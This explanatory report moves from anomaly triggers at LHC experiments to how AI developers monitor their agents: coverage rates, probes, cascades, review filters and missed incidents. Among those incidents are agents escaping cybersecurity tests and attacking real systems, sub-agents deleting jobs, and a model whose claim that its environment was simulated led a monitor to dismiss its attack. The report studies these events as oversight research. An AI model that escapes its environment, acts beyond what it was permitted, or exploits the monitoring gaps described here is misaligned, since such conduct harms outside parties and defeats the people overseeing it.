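The search on the 2016–2018 data could use only events that the ordinary triggers had recorded, which meant events with very energetic jets. To look for anomalies among the rest, the experiment has to score collisions before discarding them. CMS now does this with two algorithms that it trained on zero-bias data. They run in its Level-1 trigger, the hardware stage, which has about 4 microseconds for each decision.

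AXOL1TL examines up to 19 objects that the trigger has already identified: ten jets, four electrons or photons, four muons and the missing momentum. Gandrakota (2024), in *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment*, explains how a variational autoencoder fits into such a short time. Only the encoder runs, which reduces the event to eight numbers, and the score is the sum of their squared means:

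score = μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ₈²

This is the μ² part of the penalty in the training loss. It measures how unusual the compressed event is without rebuilding the event, and takes 50 nanoseconds.

CICADA works on a grid of 18 by 14 energy readings from the calorimeter, before the trigger has identified any objects. Its score is the average squared error over all 252 cells. The full autoencoder has about 300,000 parameters, too many for the trigger hardware, so CMS trained a "student" network, with about 10,000 parameters, to predict the score directly. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) puts its decision time at about 100 nanoseconds.

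The student can't learn from ordinary data alone, because these contain too few high scores to imitate. Gerlach, Kauffman and Mallampalli (2025), in *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection*, therefore also showed it some simulated top-quark events. They tested the full autoencoder on two other kinds of top-quark event. When a top-quark event was paired at random with an ordinary event, it scored higher 81% of the time for one kind and 85% for the other. A trigger has to do much better than that, because it must accept far fewer than one in a thousand ordinary events.

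Together the two algorithms selected more than four billion events for permanent storage in 2024. The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) describes their use as the first such deployment at the LHC. Vami reports that events no other selection would have kept made up less than 1% of the Level-1 rate. During AXOL1TL's 2024 run, CMS sent events above the nominal threshold to scouting and saved the full data only for those above a much stricter one.

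Known particles, including the J/psi and the Z boson, show up clearly in the muon pairs that the AXOL1TL trigger selected. The Z, which is rarer and more energetic, is enhanced more strongly, confirming that the trigger preferentially selects rare, energetic events. CMS has not yet searched the data for new particles.

ATLAS has been more cautious with its own anomaly trigger, GELATO, which uses one autoencoder at Level-1 and another in the high-level trigger. ATLAS monitored the Level-1 part for stability in spring 2025. In May 2026, as Giacalone reports, GELATO was running well below its target rates:

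| Stage | Events/s in May 2026 | Target events/s |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 | 1 | 500 |
| High-level trigger | 0.1 | 10 |

*Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) gives a higher target of 20 events a second for the second stage, which would still be under 1% of the roughly 3,000 events a second in the main ATLAS stream. Toffolin dates the collider's current run to 2022–2026, so ATLAS had only months left to reach either target before the run ended.

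### The score depends on how the data are described

An outlier score can change completely when the same data are written in different units. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with background values that follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a spread of 1, and signal values that follow the same curve centred on 1. Flagging values beyond 2 in either direction as outliers selects about 5% of the background and 16% of the signal, so the score is somewhat useful.

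Replacing each value with its percentile in the background makes all values equally common there, so a score based on rarity cannot pick out the signal. The signal is still distinguishable because it clusters at high percentiles. Both an autoencoder and a direct estimate of rarity failed after this change, and after another change they systematically rejected the signal. A CWoLa classifier, trained on a mixture with 10% signal, worked equally well in all three cases.

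The reason is that a change of variables from x to y multiplies every probability density by the same local factor:

p(y) = p(x) × |dx/dy|

This factor can make rare values look common, but it cancels when a method divides one density by another, as CWoLa and CATHODE in effect do. Comparing the data with a reference set, when one exists, therefore avoids the problem. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) shows that without a reference, re-expressing the data can produce any ranking, and that choosing a suitable description requires prior knowledge, for example about what anomalies are like. The effects were smaller in realistic collider data than in the bell-curve example, but not negligible.

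Choosing variables well still matters with a reference set, because no method can use a property it never receives. But adding every available property can make some signals harder to find. When CMS gave CATHODE the extra score for bottom quarks, CATHODE became better at finding signals that contained them and worse at finding the others.

### Complicated events can look new

Autoencoders tend to give high scores to complicated events, which are hard to compress even when they are ordinary. Gandrakota found that both AXOL1TL and CICADA are more likely to select events with many objects. CMS regards this as useful, since some theories predict such events and ordinary triggers often miss them. But an algorithm with this bias could easily miss a new particle that produced two simple jets. In the CMS search on stored data, the autoencoder likewise gave the best limits of any method for the six-pronged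 signal at 3 TeV but did poorly on the two-pronged one.

A partial correction is to compare each event only with others of similar complexity, for instance by setting a separate threshold for each number of jets. This stops ordinary crowded events from taking up the whole budget, but it also hides an anomaly that consists of having too many crowded events. QUAK instead favours events that resemble at least one simulated signal, which also helps to filter out detector faults. This makes it somewhat dependent on the simulated examples. When CMS removed a signal from them, QUAK's sensitivity to that signal fell by about 30%.

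### False peaks

A search for a peak goes wrong if the selection itself favours certain masses. Suppose a classifier trained on a window around 3 TeV has partly learned to recognise the mass, perhaps because heavier pairs have more energetic jets. In this invented example there is no signal at all:

| Mass of the jet pair | All events | Share kept | Events kept | Events kept at 1% throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
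| 2 TeV | 16,000 | 1% | 160 | 160 |
| 2.5 TeV | 8,000 | 1% | 80 | 80 |
| 3 TeV | 4,000 | 4% | 160 | 40 |
| 3.5 TeV | 2,000 | 1% | 20 | 20 |

The number of events falls smoothly with mass before the selection, but the selected events have a convincing peak at 3 TeV. The last column shows the correction CMS used for its autoencoder, which would otherwise have marked heavy pairs as anomalous simply because they are rare. A second network set the threshold at each mass so that the same share of events always passed.

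This correction could also flatten a real peak by adapting to it. CMS therefore split the data into four parts, set the threshold for each part using the other three, and smoothed the result.

The other methods need different corrections. For CWoLa Hunting, CMS weighted the training events so that jets in the window and the sidebands had the same momentum distribution. In simulations, this weighting made the mass distribution of the selected background smooth instead of badly distorted. CATHODE avoids the problem if its synthetic events reproduce the link between mass and the other properties, but *Signal-Aware Contrastive Latent Spaces for Anomaly Detection* (2026) still treats avoiding artificial peaks as a critical requirement.

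Physicists can also test for false peaks. CMS ran its whole search on simulated background and on real events from a region where it expected almost no signal, and found no significant excess in either. *Likelihood-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in CMS Dijet Events* (2026) retrains its model after removing the link with mass, and compares the results with those from shuffled data. False peaks are harder to correct afterwards when they come from a live trigger. A first check of the pairs of jets, muons and photons selected by the AXOL1TL trigger showed no sign of them.

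Even a perfect selection can't prevent a false alarm if the data already contain a peak with an ordinary cause. In the first box of the LHC Olympics, an unusual setting in the simulation software created a bump in the background, and one team, searching by hand, reported it as an anomaly.

### Chance excesses

The more places physicists search, the more likely they are to find an impressive excess by luck, which they call the look-elsewhere effect. Because of this effect, the LIGO teams had to allow for all six of their search categories when they judged the 2010 test signal.

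The CMS search tested masses from 1.8 to 6 TeV in steps of 0.1 TeV, which makes 43 masses. With six selections, counting both versions of CATHODE, that is up to 258 tests. In any one test, chance produces an excess of 2.9 sigma or more with a probability p of about 0.0019, or 1 in 540. If N tests are independent, the probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If all 258 tests were independent, the probability of at least one excess this large by chance would be 38%. The true figure is lower because neighbouring masses share events and the methods overlap, but even 43 independent tests would give 8%, so the 2.9-sigma excess is unremarkable. A 5-sigma excess has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million in a single test, and still only 1 in 13,000 across 258 tests.

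The correction makes very broad searches less sensitive. If a search covers a million places and the chance of any false alarm is to stay at 1%, it can accept an excess only when the probability of chance alone producing one that large at a single place is below about 1 in 100 million. A real but modest signal would fail that test, although it might easily have passed in a search of one place.

CWoLa and CATHODE also have a less obvious form of this problem. When no signal is present, their classifiers learn chance differences between the two sets, and using them to score the same events would produce a false excess. CMS therefore divided the data into five parts and scored each part only with classifiers trained on the others.

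By the same principle, the most reliable way to check any anomaly is to collect new data and repeat only the test that produced it. If the 2.9 sigma excess at 2.3 TeV was luck, a similar one has only a 1-in-540 chance of appearing there again.

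## How do AI developers choose which agent activity to review?

In *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, the research organisation GovAI reports that it knows of only two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that have published anything about offline monitoring, which means checking their own agents' actions after the fact. The two differ most in how much the monitor reads. OpenAI gives it nearly all internal coding traffic, while Anthropic samples at rates that depend on the type of traffic.

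### OpenAI reads nearly everything

In March 2026 OpenAI said that its monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Most of the remaining 0.1% came from unusual or local set-ups that OpenAI had not yet covered. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time. It received everything the agent had seen and done, including its reasoning and tool calls, and the more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes.

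OpenAI also checks each trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models, which gives some protection against a model overlooking misbehaviour by a copy of itself. Because so little traffic goes unmonitored, which cases people see depends almost entirely on how severe the monitors rate them.

### Anthropic samples by type of traffic

In each step of a run, the agent's model receives a prompt, which normally contains everything that has happened so far, and writes a completion, which contains its reasoning and next action. Anthropic has one monitor that reads only completions and another that also reads prompts. Completions are usually much shorter than prompts, so reading them alone takes less compute, but the completion-only monitor can't compare the action with what the user asked for.

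Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, gave the sampling rates for both. The company's August Risk Report repeated them, according to the passages that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in a commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026):

| Internal traffic at Anthropic | What the monitor reads | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with extended reasoning in the most common agent set-ups | Completion | 100% |
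| Other steps with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Completion | 5% |
| Steps in common coding set-ups where a tool call might have an impact | Prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompt and completion | A further 0.02%, not consistently |
| Anything the completion monitor flags | Prompt and completion | 100% |

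These rates apply to most but not all internal users, and the August report also excluded some non-coding uses. The main change between the two reports was that Claude Opus 4.8 replaced Opus 4.6 as the model that reads prompts and completions. Anthropic gave no new rates when it widened its monitoring at the end of August, so the table probably understates current coverage.

The 25% rate covers more than it seems to, because a later prompt normally includes the earlier steps. If the monitor samples each step independently, it sees a harmful action with probability

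1 − 0.75ᵐ⁺¹

where m is the number of eligible steps that follow the action. With nine more steps the probability is 94%, but for an action in the last step it is only 25%. At the 0.2% rate, even nine more steps give only 2%. Overall, roughly half of the text from Anthropic's common agent set-ups reaches this monitor at some point, as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes. The completion monitor helps with the last steps, as long as they contain extended reasoning.

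In April, Anthropic logged all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and most evaluations, but the offline pipeline did not cover reinforcement learning or most evaluations. Training had its own monitors. Anthropic later wrote that, for evaluations, it generally ran automated reviews only on a sample of transcripts after the fact. It named this as the gap in its system after that summer's security incidents.

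Anthropic's monitors check for harms on a written list, much as a trigger menu specifies particular particles to look for. The list includes deceiving the user, sabotaging the task, weakening security and making agents harder to observe. Mowshowitz would add anything the monitor can't explain, arguing that a strange step is worth a look even if it turns out to be harmless. That would be a crude anomaly trigger, with the anomaly score based on how hard a step is for a language model to explain.

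### Probes: a check that costs almost nothing

Using a large model to read everything is expensive. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that this kind of monitoring could double the cost of running a system if the monitor is about as capable as the model it checks. Developers usually use a cascade instead, in which cheap checks screen all the traffic and more expensive ones examine what is left. The best-documented AI cascades screen customers' conversations for attempts to get help with weapons or cyberattacks. They were not built to catch agents that misbehave on their own, but the engineering is much the same.

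The cheapest check is a probe. As a language model processes text, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers of the network use to work out what comes next. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds them up and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here the x's are activations, the w's are weights and b is a constant. Developers find the weights by training on examples labelled harmful or harmless. Suppose a token has just three activations, 2, −1 and 3, the weights are 1, 2 and 0.5, and b is −2.5. The total is 2 − 2 + 1.5 − 2.5 = −1, and the score is 0.27. A real model has thousands of activations per token, but calculating the sum still takes very little computation compared with producing the activations, which the model has to do anyway.

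Scoring every token separately would cause many false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) therefore averages the totals over a sliding window of tokens during training. If one token in a window of ten has a total of 9 and the others each have −2, the average is −0.9 and the score is 0.29, whereas that one token would have scored 0.9999 on its own. The paper also adjusts the training so that the probe can rate the beginning of a conversation as harmless even if it turns harmful later.

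Long texts cause the opposite problem, which matters a great deal for agents. A probe that averages over a whole text can miss a short harmful passage. Suppose a transcript of 100,000 tokens contains a 100-token harmful passage, and each token in it scores 5 while every other token scores −1. The average is −0.994, compared with −1 without the harmful passage. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones, and that training on long texts to fix this cost more than ten times as much. They got better results by changing how the probe combines its scores. One version takes the highest token score, and another takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. Either would give 5 in the example.

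Probes need a model's activations, so a developer can use them only on models it runs itself. A company that rents an agent from a developer normally receives just the text.

### Passing doubtful cases up the chain

Google DeepMind's cascade uses two thresholds. The system treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as harmful if it is above the upper one. Only requests in between go to a language model, which decides. Kramár and colleagues tested this on requests for help with cyberattacks, a hard case because attackers and defenders often ask for similar things.

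The best probes had error rates comparable to those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The error rate is a weighted mix of missed attacks and false alarms, with false alarms on ordinary traffic counting most. Using a probe and sending 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than using either alone, although the error bars were wide. One cascade had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Google has since put probes into the versions of Gemini that customers use.

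With these proportions, the developer with 10 million agent runs a week would spend much less on monitoring. If having a large model read every run costs $1 million a week, using a probe on every run costs a ten-thousandth of that, or $100, and sending 8% of runs to the large model adds $80,000.

Anthropic's cascade differs in that its first stage cannot block anything. It either passes a conversation or sends it to a better classifier, and only the better one can refuse a request. The first stage can therefore flag far too much without annoying customers, and Cunningham and colleagues set its threshold so that it caught the vast majority of known attacks. The same paper reports what each change in design saved:

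| Design | What checks a conversation | Cost, with the single large classifier as 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | One classifier for the request, a smaller one for the answer | 67 |
| Single large classifier | One classifier that reads the answer together with the request | 100 |
| Cascade | A classifier a third of the size, then a large one for about 10% of traffic | 19 |
| Cascade with probes | A probe, then a probe and a classifier together | Under 2.5 |

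The third design saves less than it might because the small classifier still has to read everything. If the large classifier costs 1 per conversation, the small one costs about 0.33 and the large one adds 0.1 × 1, so the small one accounts for 77% of the total cost. Much of the saving in that row came from newer models and faster software, which would have cut the cost of a single classifier by two thirds anyway. Replacing the small classifier with a probe removes most of the remaining cost.

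The version with probes also raised fewer false alarms. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The version with probes flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial where it blocked nothing. Some of those flags may have been correct, so its false positive rate was at most 0.05%.

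Probes and text classifiers also make different mistakes, so the last design uses both in its second stage. Because a probe uses activations and a classifier uses the text, their mistakes should be more independent than those of two language models given the same transcript.

The first stage can be a simple text scan that uses no machine learning. Anthropic began its search of 481 million old transcripts by scanning for things like web addresses and public IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers on the internet. This works when a harm leaves a fixed pattern in the text, but it would be useless for finding an agent that misreports its results.

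Anthropic's published description of its offline pipeline for internal agents lists no probes or small classifiers. Instead, sampling decides which traffic goes to a large reasoning model, the first model in the cascade. A probe would select runs by their content rather than their source. It is not known whether a probe could recognise sabotage or a reckless deletion as well as it recognises a request for malware, because neither of the 2026 papers on probes tested this.

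### A second stage before the reviewers

Anthropic uses a second stage to remove common kinds of false positives from its monitors' flags before staff review them. A summarising tool then picks out the most worrying remaining cases for staff to read. In April, the second stage removed 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads prompts and completions. When Anthropic planted five test cases in a day's traffic, four made it through every stage.

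Suppose the developer with 100 serious incidents a week adds a similar stage. It keeps 80% of the real incidents the monitor has flagged and 1% of the false positives:

| In one week | Real incidents | Harmless runs | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Monitor flags | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Second stage keeps | 72 | 100 | 42% |
| Reviewers read | 21 | 29 | 42% |

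Fifty reviews now find about 21 incidents instead of 0.45, with the same monitor and staff. Of the other 79 incidents, 51 are still in the queue at the end of the week. The remaining 28 never reach the queue because the monitor misses 10 and the second stage drops 18.

It is easier to see why the gain is so large by writing the figures as odds, meaning real incidents divided by harmless runs. Each stage multiplies the odds by its recall divided by its false positive rate:

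0.00001 × (0.9 ÷ 0.001) × (0.8 ÷ 0.01) = 0.72

Odds of 0.72 correspond to a precision of 0.72 ÷ 1.72, or 42%. The second stage multiplies the odds by 80, less than the monitor's 900, but its false positive rate applies to harmless runs that the monitor has already flagged by mistake. These are harder to tell from real incidents than ordinary runs are. A developer therefore has to measure the rate on flagged runs, since measuring it on ordinary traffic would greatly underestimate it.

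The number of incidents reviewers find is a poor guide to how many the second stage loses. Mowshowitz reads the August report as showing that Anthropic's second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but lost most of the true positives in two tests. Suppose the stage in the example did the same, keeping 54 of the 10,000 false positives but only 36 of the 90 real incidents. Fifty reviews would find 20 incidents, almost the same as before, but 64 incidents a week would never reach reviewers, up from 28.

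Anthropic acknowledged in April that it regularly changed the filters in this stage without measuring the effect on recall. The stage focused on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour, and it dropped two cases the monitor had flagged in which an agent had mistakenly deleted large numbers of computing jobs.

GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of planted attacks that reach human review and the share that reviewers then escalate, because the first monitor's detection rate can be high even when later filters discard much of what it catches.

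### Stopping an action or finding it later

An offline monitor reviews actions after they happen, so it can't prevent them. Anthropic relies on it for actions that staff can reverse, or whose damage is small compared with the value of learning that a model takes them. Other actions need a check before they run.

Anthropic uses several checks on agent activity. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* describes auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding tool that decides whether an agent's next action should go ahead. In August 2026, the company added a classifier to its cybersecurity tests that watches for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags something, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also has a Claude model review proposed changes to its infrastructure code before they are added to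 the shared codebase. This review delays only the final result, so the agent can work freely until then.

False positives are much more costly in a system that blocks. A false flag in an offline queue takes up some of a reviewer's time, or none if nobody reads it, whereas a false block interrupts somebody's work. They also accumulate, because a blocking check has to decide at every step. If an agent takes 100 steps and the check wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless steps, the share of harmless runs it interrupts at least once is

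1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%

For the developer in the example, that would be about 950,000 runs a week. Limiting interruptions to 0.1% of runs would require the check to block no more than one harmless step in 100,000.

A blocking check also has less information than an offline monitor. It can use only the run up to the current step, and it must be fast enough not to slow the agent down. An offline monitor can use the whole trajectory, including what the agent did next and how it described its work at the end. For example, deleting a test might look like tidying when it happens, but like deception once the agent's final summary lists the test as converted. Apollo Research's offline monitors therefore give a whole trajectory a severity score from 1 to 10, whereas auto mode gives a yes or no for each action. Reviewers can also use the scores to start with the worst cases.

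OpenAI's 30 minutes falls in between. It is soon enough to stop an agent that is several hours into a damaging project, but too late to stop one from deleting a directory, which takes less than a second. GovAI wants companies to report the delay between an attack and its detection, because a monitor with the same recall can be very useful or of little use depending on how quickly the damage is done.

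### Reading everything or sampling by risk

Sampling limits recall however good the monitor is, because a monitor can't flag incidents in activity it doesn't read. Suppose that 80 of the developer's 100 weekly incidents happen in common set-ups, where the monitor reads everything, and 20 happen in other traffic, of which it reads 0.2%. It flags 72 of the 80 but misses nearly all of the 20, flagging only 0.04 of them on average. Its recall is 90% in the common set-ups but 72% overall.

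Anthropic has an argument for why incomplete coverage may still be enough. A model that is willing to do something harmful will probably do it more than once, which gives the monitor more chances. Suppose it has n good opportunities and acts on each with the same probability, independently of the others. Even if that probability makes a single attempt as likely as possible, the chance of exactly one attempt is

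(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹

This approaches 37% as n grows, so 63% of the time the model either never acts or acts at least twice.

A second chance to catch an agent helps a lot when coverage is high. A monitor that reads everything and catches 90% of attempts will catch at least one of two 99% of the time. If it reads only 0.2% of the traffic, that chance falls to 0.4%, and it would take about 1,700 attempts to reach 95%. The argument is therefore strong for Anthropic's most closely watched traffic but weak for the rest. It also doesn't apply to a single mistake that can't be undone.

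The main argument for sampling is cost. The money spent on reading low-risk traffic could instead pay for a better monitor, or for a second reading of the runs with the most dangerous permissions. Low-risk traffic also adds false positives to the review queue. Suppose half of the developer's runs are low-risk and contain only five of the 100 incidents. If the monitor skips that half, the second stage passes on about 68 real incidents and 50 false positives, and 50 reviews find 29 incidents instead of 21.

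But the developer could get the same 29 by having the monitor read everything and telling reviewers to start with flags from the riskier half. The other flags would stay on file in case they were needed later. So sampling by risk makes sense for reviewers' time, which is scarce whatever the monitor does. It makes sense for the monitor's own reading only if the computing needed to read everything is too expensive, and OpenAI's 99.9% suggests that it isn't for internal coding. That may not hold for customers' traffic, because there is much more of it.

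When reviewing everything is too expensive, reviewing a small sample is still much better than reviewing nothing. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's practice of not reviewing steps that supposedly can't do harm, and argues that every output should have at least a small chance of being randomly checked. Physicists have a statistical reason to agree, since weighting can correct for an item's low chance of selection, but not if that chance is zero.

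The 0.02% of all traffic that Anthropic reviews is close to such a sample, except that its coverage is inconsistent. At that rate, the developer in the example would check 2,000 random runs a week. The sample would be nearly useless for catching serious incidents, because it would include one only about once a year. But if agents misreported unfinished work in 1% of runs, it would include about 20 cases a week, some of them from traffic that nobody had thought worth watching.

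## What has monitoring of AI agents missed, and how would anyone know?

A monitor leaves no record of the incidents it misses, so developers usually learn about them in other ways, such as visible damage, an outside tip, a similar incident at another company or a deliberate test. Most of the public detail about missed incidents comes from Anthropic. No rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, so Anthropic's disclosures don't show that its monitoring is worse than its rivals'.

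| Case at Anthropic | Logged? | Flagged? | Reviewed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins during cybersecurity tests | Yes | Automated checks generally covered only a sample | Not for months |
| Contractors' exchanges without biological-weapons classifiers | Transcripts yes, flags no | No | Only afterwards |
| Sub-agents that deleted computing jobs | No | No | No |
| Replay of the Claude Mythos 5 break-in | Yes | No | – |
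| Faulty training environments | Yes | Yes | Yes, but reviewers dismissed some correct flags |

### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic began searching its own test records two days later and found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration had left supposedly sealed tests connected to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two victims Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

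The logs had captured the incidents, which were found in the stored transcripts three months later. They were missed at first because Anthropic generally ran automated checks on only a sample of its test transcripts.

How small a sample is uncertain. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* puts the cyber incidents on traffic sampled at 0.2%, but Anthropic gave no rate when it described the gap in its post of 31 August. Even if 0.2% is right, it may not fully explain the miss, because each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. Suppose a run continued for 500 steps after the first harmful action, and every later prompt still contained that action. A monitor that sampled 0.2% of steps would read about it with probability

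1 − 0.998⁵⁰¹ = 63%

The real figure would be lower if the agent's software shortened or removed old steps. But with seven such runs, a monitor sampling at that rate could well have read some of the evidence without anyone acting on it. In that case, sampling more would not be enough to fix the problem.

Nobody noticed these break-ins until events at another company prompted a search. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, cites them as evidence against one of Anthropic's safety arguments, that its automated monitoring would reveal a seriously misbehaving model. The office of US Representative Casar likewise argues in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins.

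The search itself was incomplete because Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to go through the transcripts quickly. Staff found the missed batch in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate the incidents. That batch contained the fourth incident, which happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Even if the search had recognised every incident in the 141,006 runs it covered, it would have found only three of the four.

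The wider search of 481 million transcripts covered training environments, sub-agent logs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

Finding all four known incidents is a reasonable test of a search, but four is a very small number. A search that finds only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴). Anthropic also knew about these four before it began, and could look for more of the same kind. The search began with a scan for signs of internet access, which would miss an agent that sabotaged something without going online.

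### Eleven months without flags

Anthropic runs classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors test its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reports that a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of flags. The concern here was people misusing a model rather than an agent misbehaving on its own, but the same kind of fault could disable an agent monitor.

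The fault was hard to notice because a developer sees no flags either when a classifier is off or when nobody asks for anything dangerous. Planting one dangerous request a day would have exposed the fault, because staff would have noticed that the expected flag was missing. But Anthropic was not looking at its contractor platforms, which its February 2026 risk report had not considered as a source of risk.

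Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could check them late. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during the eleven months, and Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
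| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 conversations they read, though a handful could have served both harmless and harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is good evidence about the 62, but weaker evidence about the red-teaming transcripts. Finding no misuse in a sample of 30 is compatible with misuse in up to about one in ten of those transcripts. Red-teaming can't be assumed innocent either, because Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, including as a red-teamer.

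The review also can't show how much Sonnet 5 missed, but the red-teaming offers a way to estimate this. In some of those exercises, people deliberately asked for dangerous biological information, so the share of their conversations that Sonnet 5 flagged would be a rough measure of its recall.

Anthropic concluded that other similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely to exist. It also raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

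### When damage is the only alarm

Staff learned of the unlogged sub-agents only because one of them deleted many computing jobs. If it had instead copied some data or changed a rarely checked setting, Anthropic might still not know about it.

Incidents discovered through the damage they cause are a poor guide to those that go unnoticed. Suppose ten unlogged agents do something harmful in a year, and two of them break something that people use every day. The developer hears about only those two, both accidents, and may conclude that its unlogged agents make mistakes but never hide what they do.

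Logging the sub-agents might not have been enough, because the monitor had flagged two similar deletions and Anthropic's second-stage filter dropped both. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company now has blocking controls that would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from running without permission checks. As of the report, offline monitoring still did not cover every employee or all work on sensitive clusters.

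Tips from outside can reveal incidents that do no visible damage. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained a key to models they were not supposed to use, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. Anthropic closed the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it had been open for several weeks.

### An explanation that the monitor accepted

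Anthropic also tested whether its current checks would have caught the break-ins. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents, and auto mode would have blocked two. New monitors that block actions during a test caught this behaviour reliably. But Anthropic reported that new offline monitors that read an agent's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true and classified the attack as causing no real harm.

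The monitor had already read the transcript, so more logging or sampling would not have helped. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was trying to deceive the monitor or hide what it did. A model can apparently mislead a monitor just by giving a mistaken or biased account of its situation.

Anthropic's staff made a similar mistake in July, when they called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because Claude had described the systems it attacked as part of a simulation. After a longer investigation, they decided that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards concluding that the systems were simulated. They also wrote that they should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what it said.

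In one experiment, Anthropic gave separate copies of Mythos 5 individual tool results from the run, without the reasoning and actions that led to them. These copies were much more likely to take the results as evidence of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the run. A second monitor that reads tool results but not the agent's reasoning might therefore catch some incidents that the main monitor dismisses. It would have to run alongside the main monitor, because reasoning often reveals things that tool results don't.

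The successes in this test call for some caution because Anthropic built some of the monitors after the incidents, when it already knew what they had to catch, and because three incidents are too few to measure recall.

### Correct flags that reviewers dismissed

Human reviewers can also wrongly dismiss an incident that monitoring has caught. Anthropic trains its models partly on simulated tasks, called training environments, and some of these accidentally reward cheating. Automated checks flag suspect environments, and a person decides what to do about each one. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. It found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left faulty environments in training for too long.

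In April, Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from rewarding cheating to having broken tasks. It has since begun to tighten the criteria for dismissing a flag.

This kind of error also distorts the figures a developer uses to judge its monitor, because a wrongly dismissed incident is recorded as a false positive. Suppose reviewers at the developer with 10 million runs a week read 50 flagged runs, of which 21 contain a serious incident, and dismiss seven of the 21. The developer will record 14 incidents and calculate the monitor's precision as 28%, when the true figure is 42%. It may then raise the monitor's threshold to reduce false positives, and miss more real incidents. Having a second person read some of the dismissed flags without knowing the first verdict would reveal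 the problem and take a modest amount of time.

### Comparing a monitor with employees' reports

OpenAI says its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently reported as suspicious. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence that the monitor misses little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

Suppose that 40 of a developer's 100 incidents are obvious and 60 are subtle. Employees report ten, all of them obvious. The monitor catches all 40 obvious incidents but only 15 of the subtle ones. It has caught ten out of ten reported cases, yet its recall is 55%. (This is the same weakness that affects any estimate from the overlap of two selectors.)

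The comparison is more informative when an employee reports something the monitor did not flag, because that is a definite miss and staff can study the transcript. OpenAI's perfect score still makes it less likely that the monitor, which reads tens of millions of trajectories, overlooks things an ordinary colleague would notice.

### Following planted cases to the end

Planted test cases avoid the main difficulty in measuring recall, because the developer knows how many there are. OpenAI and Anthropic both use them. Staff construct a transcript in which an agent does something harmful, such as sabotaging an experiment, and check whether the monitor flags it.

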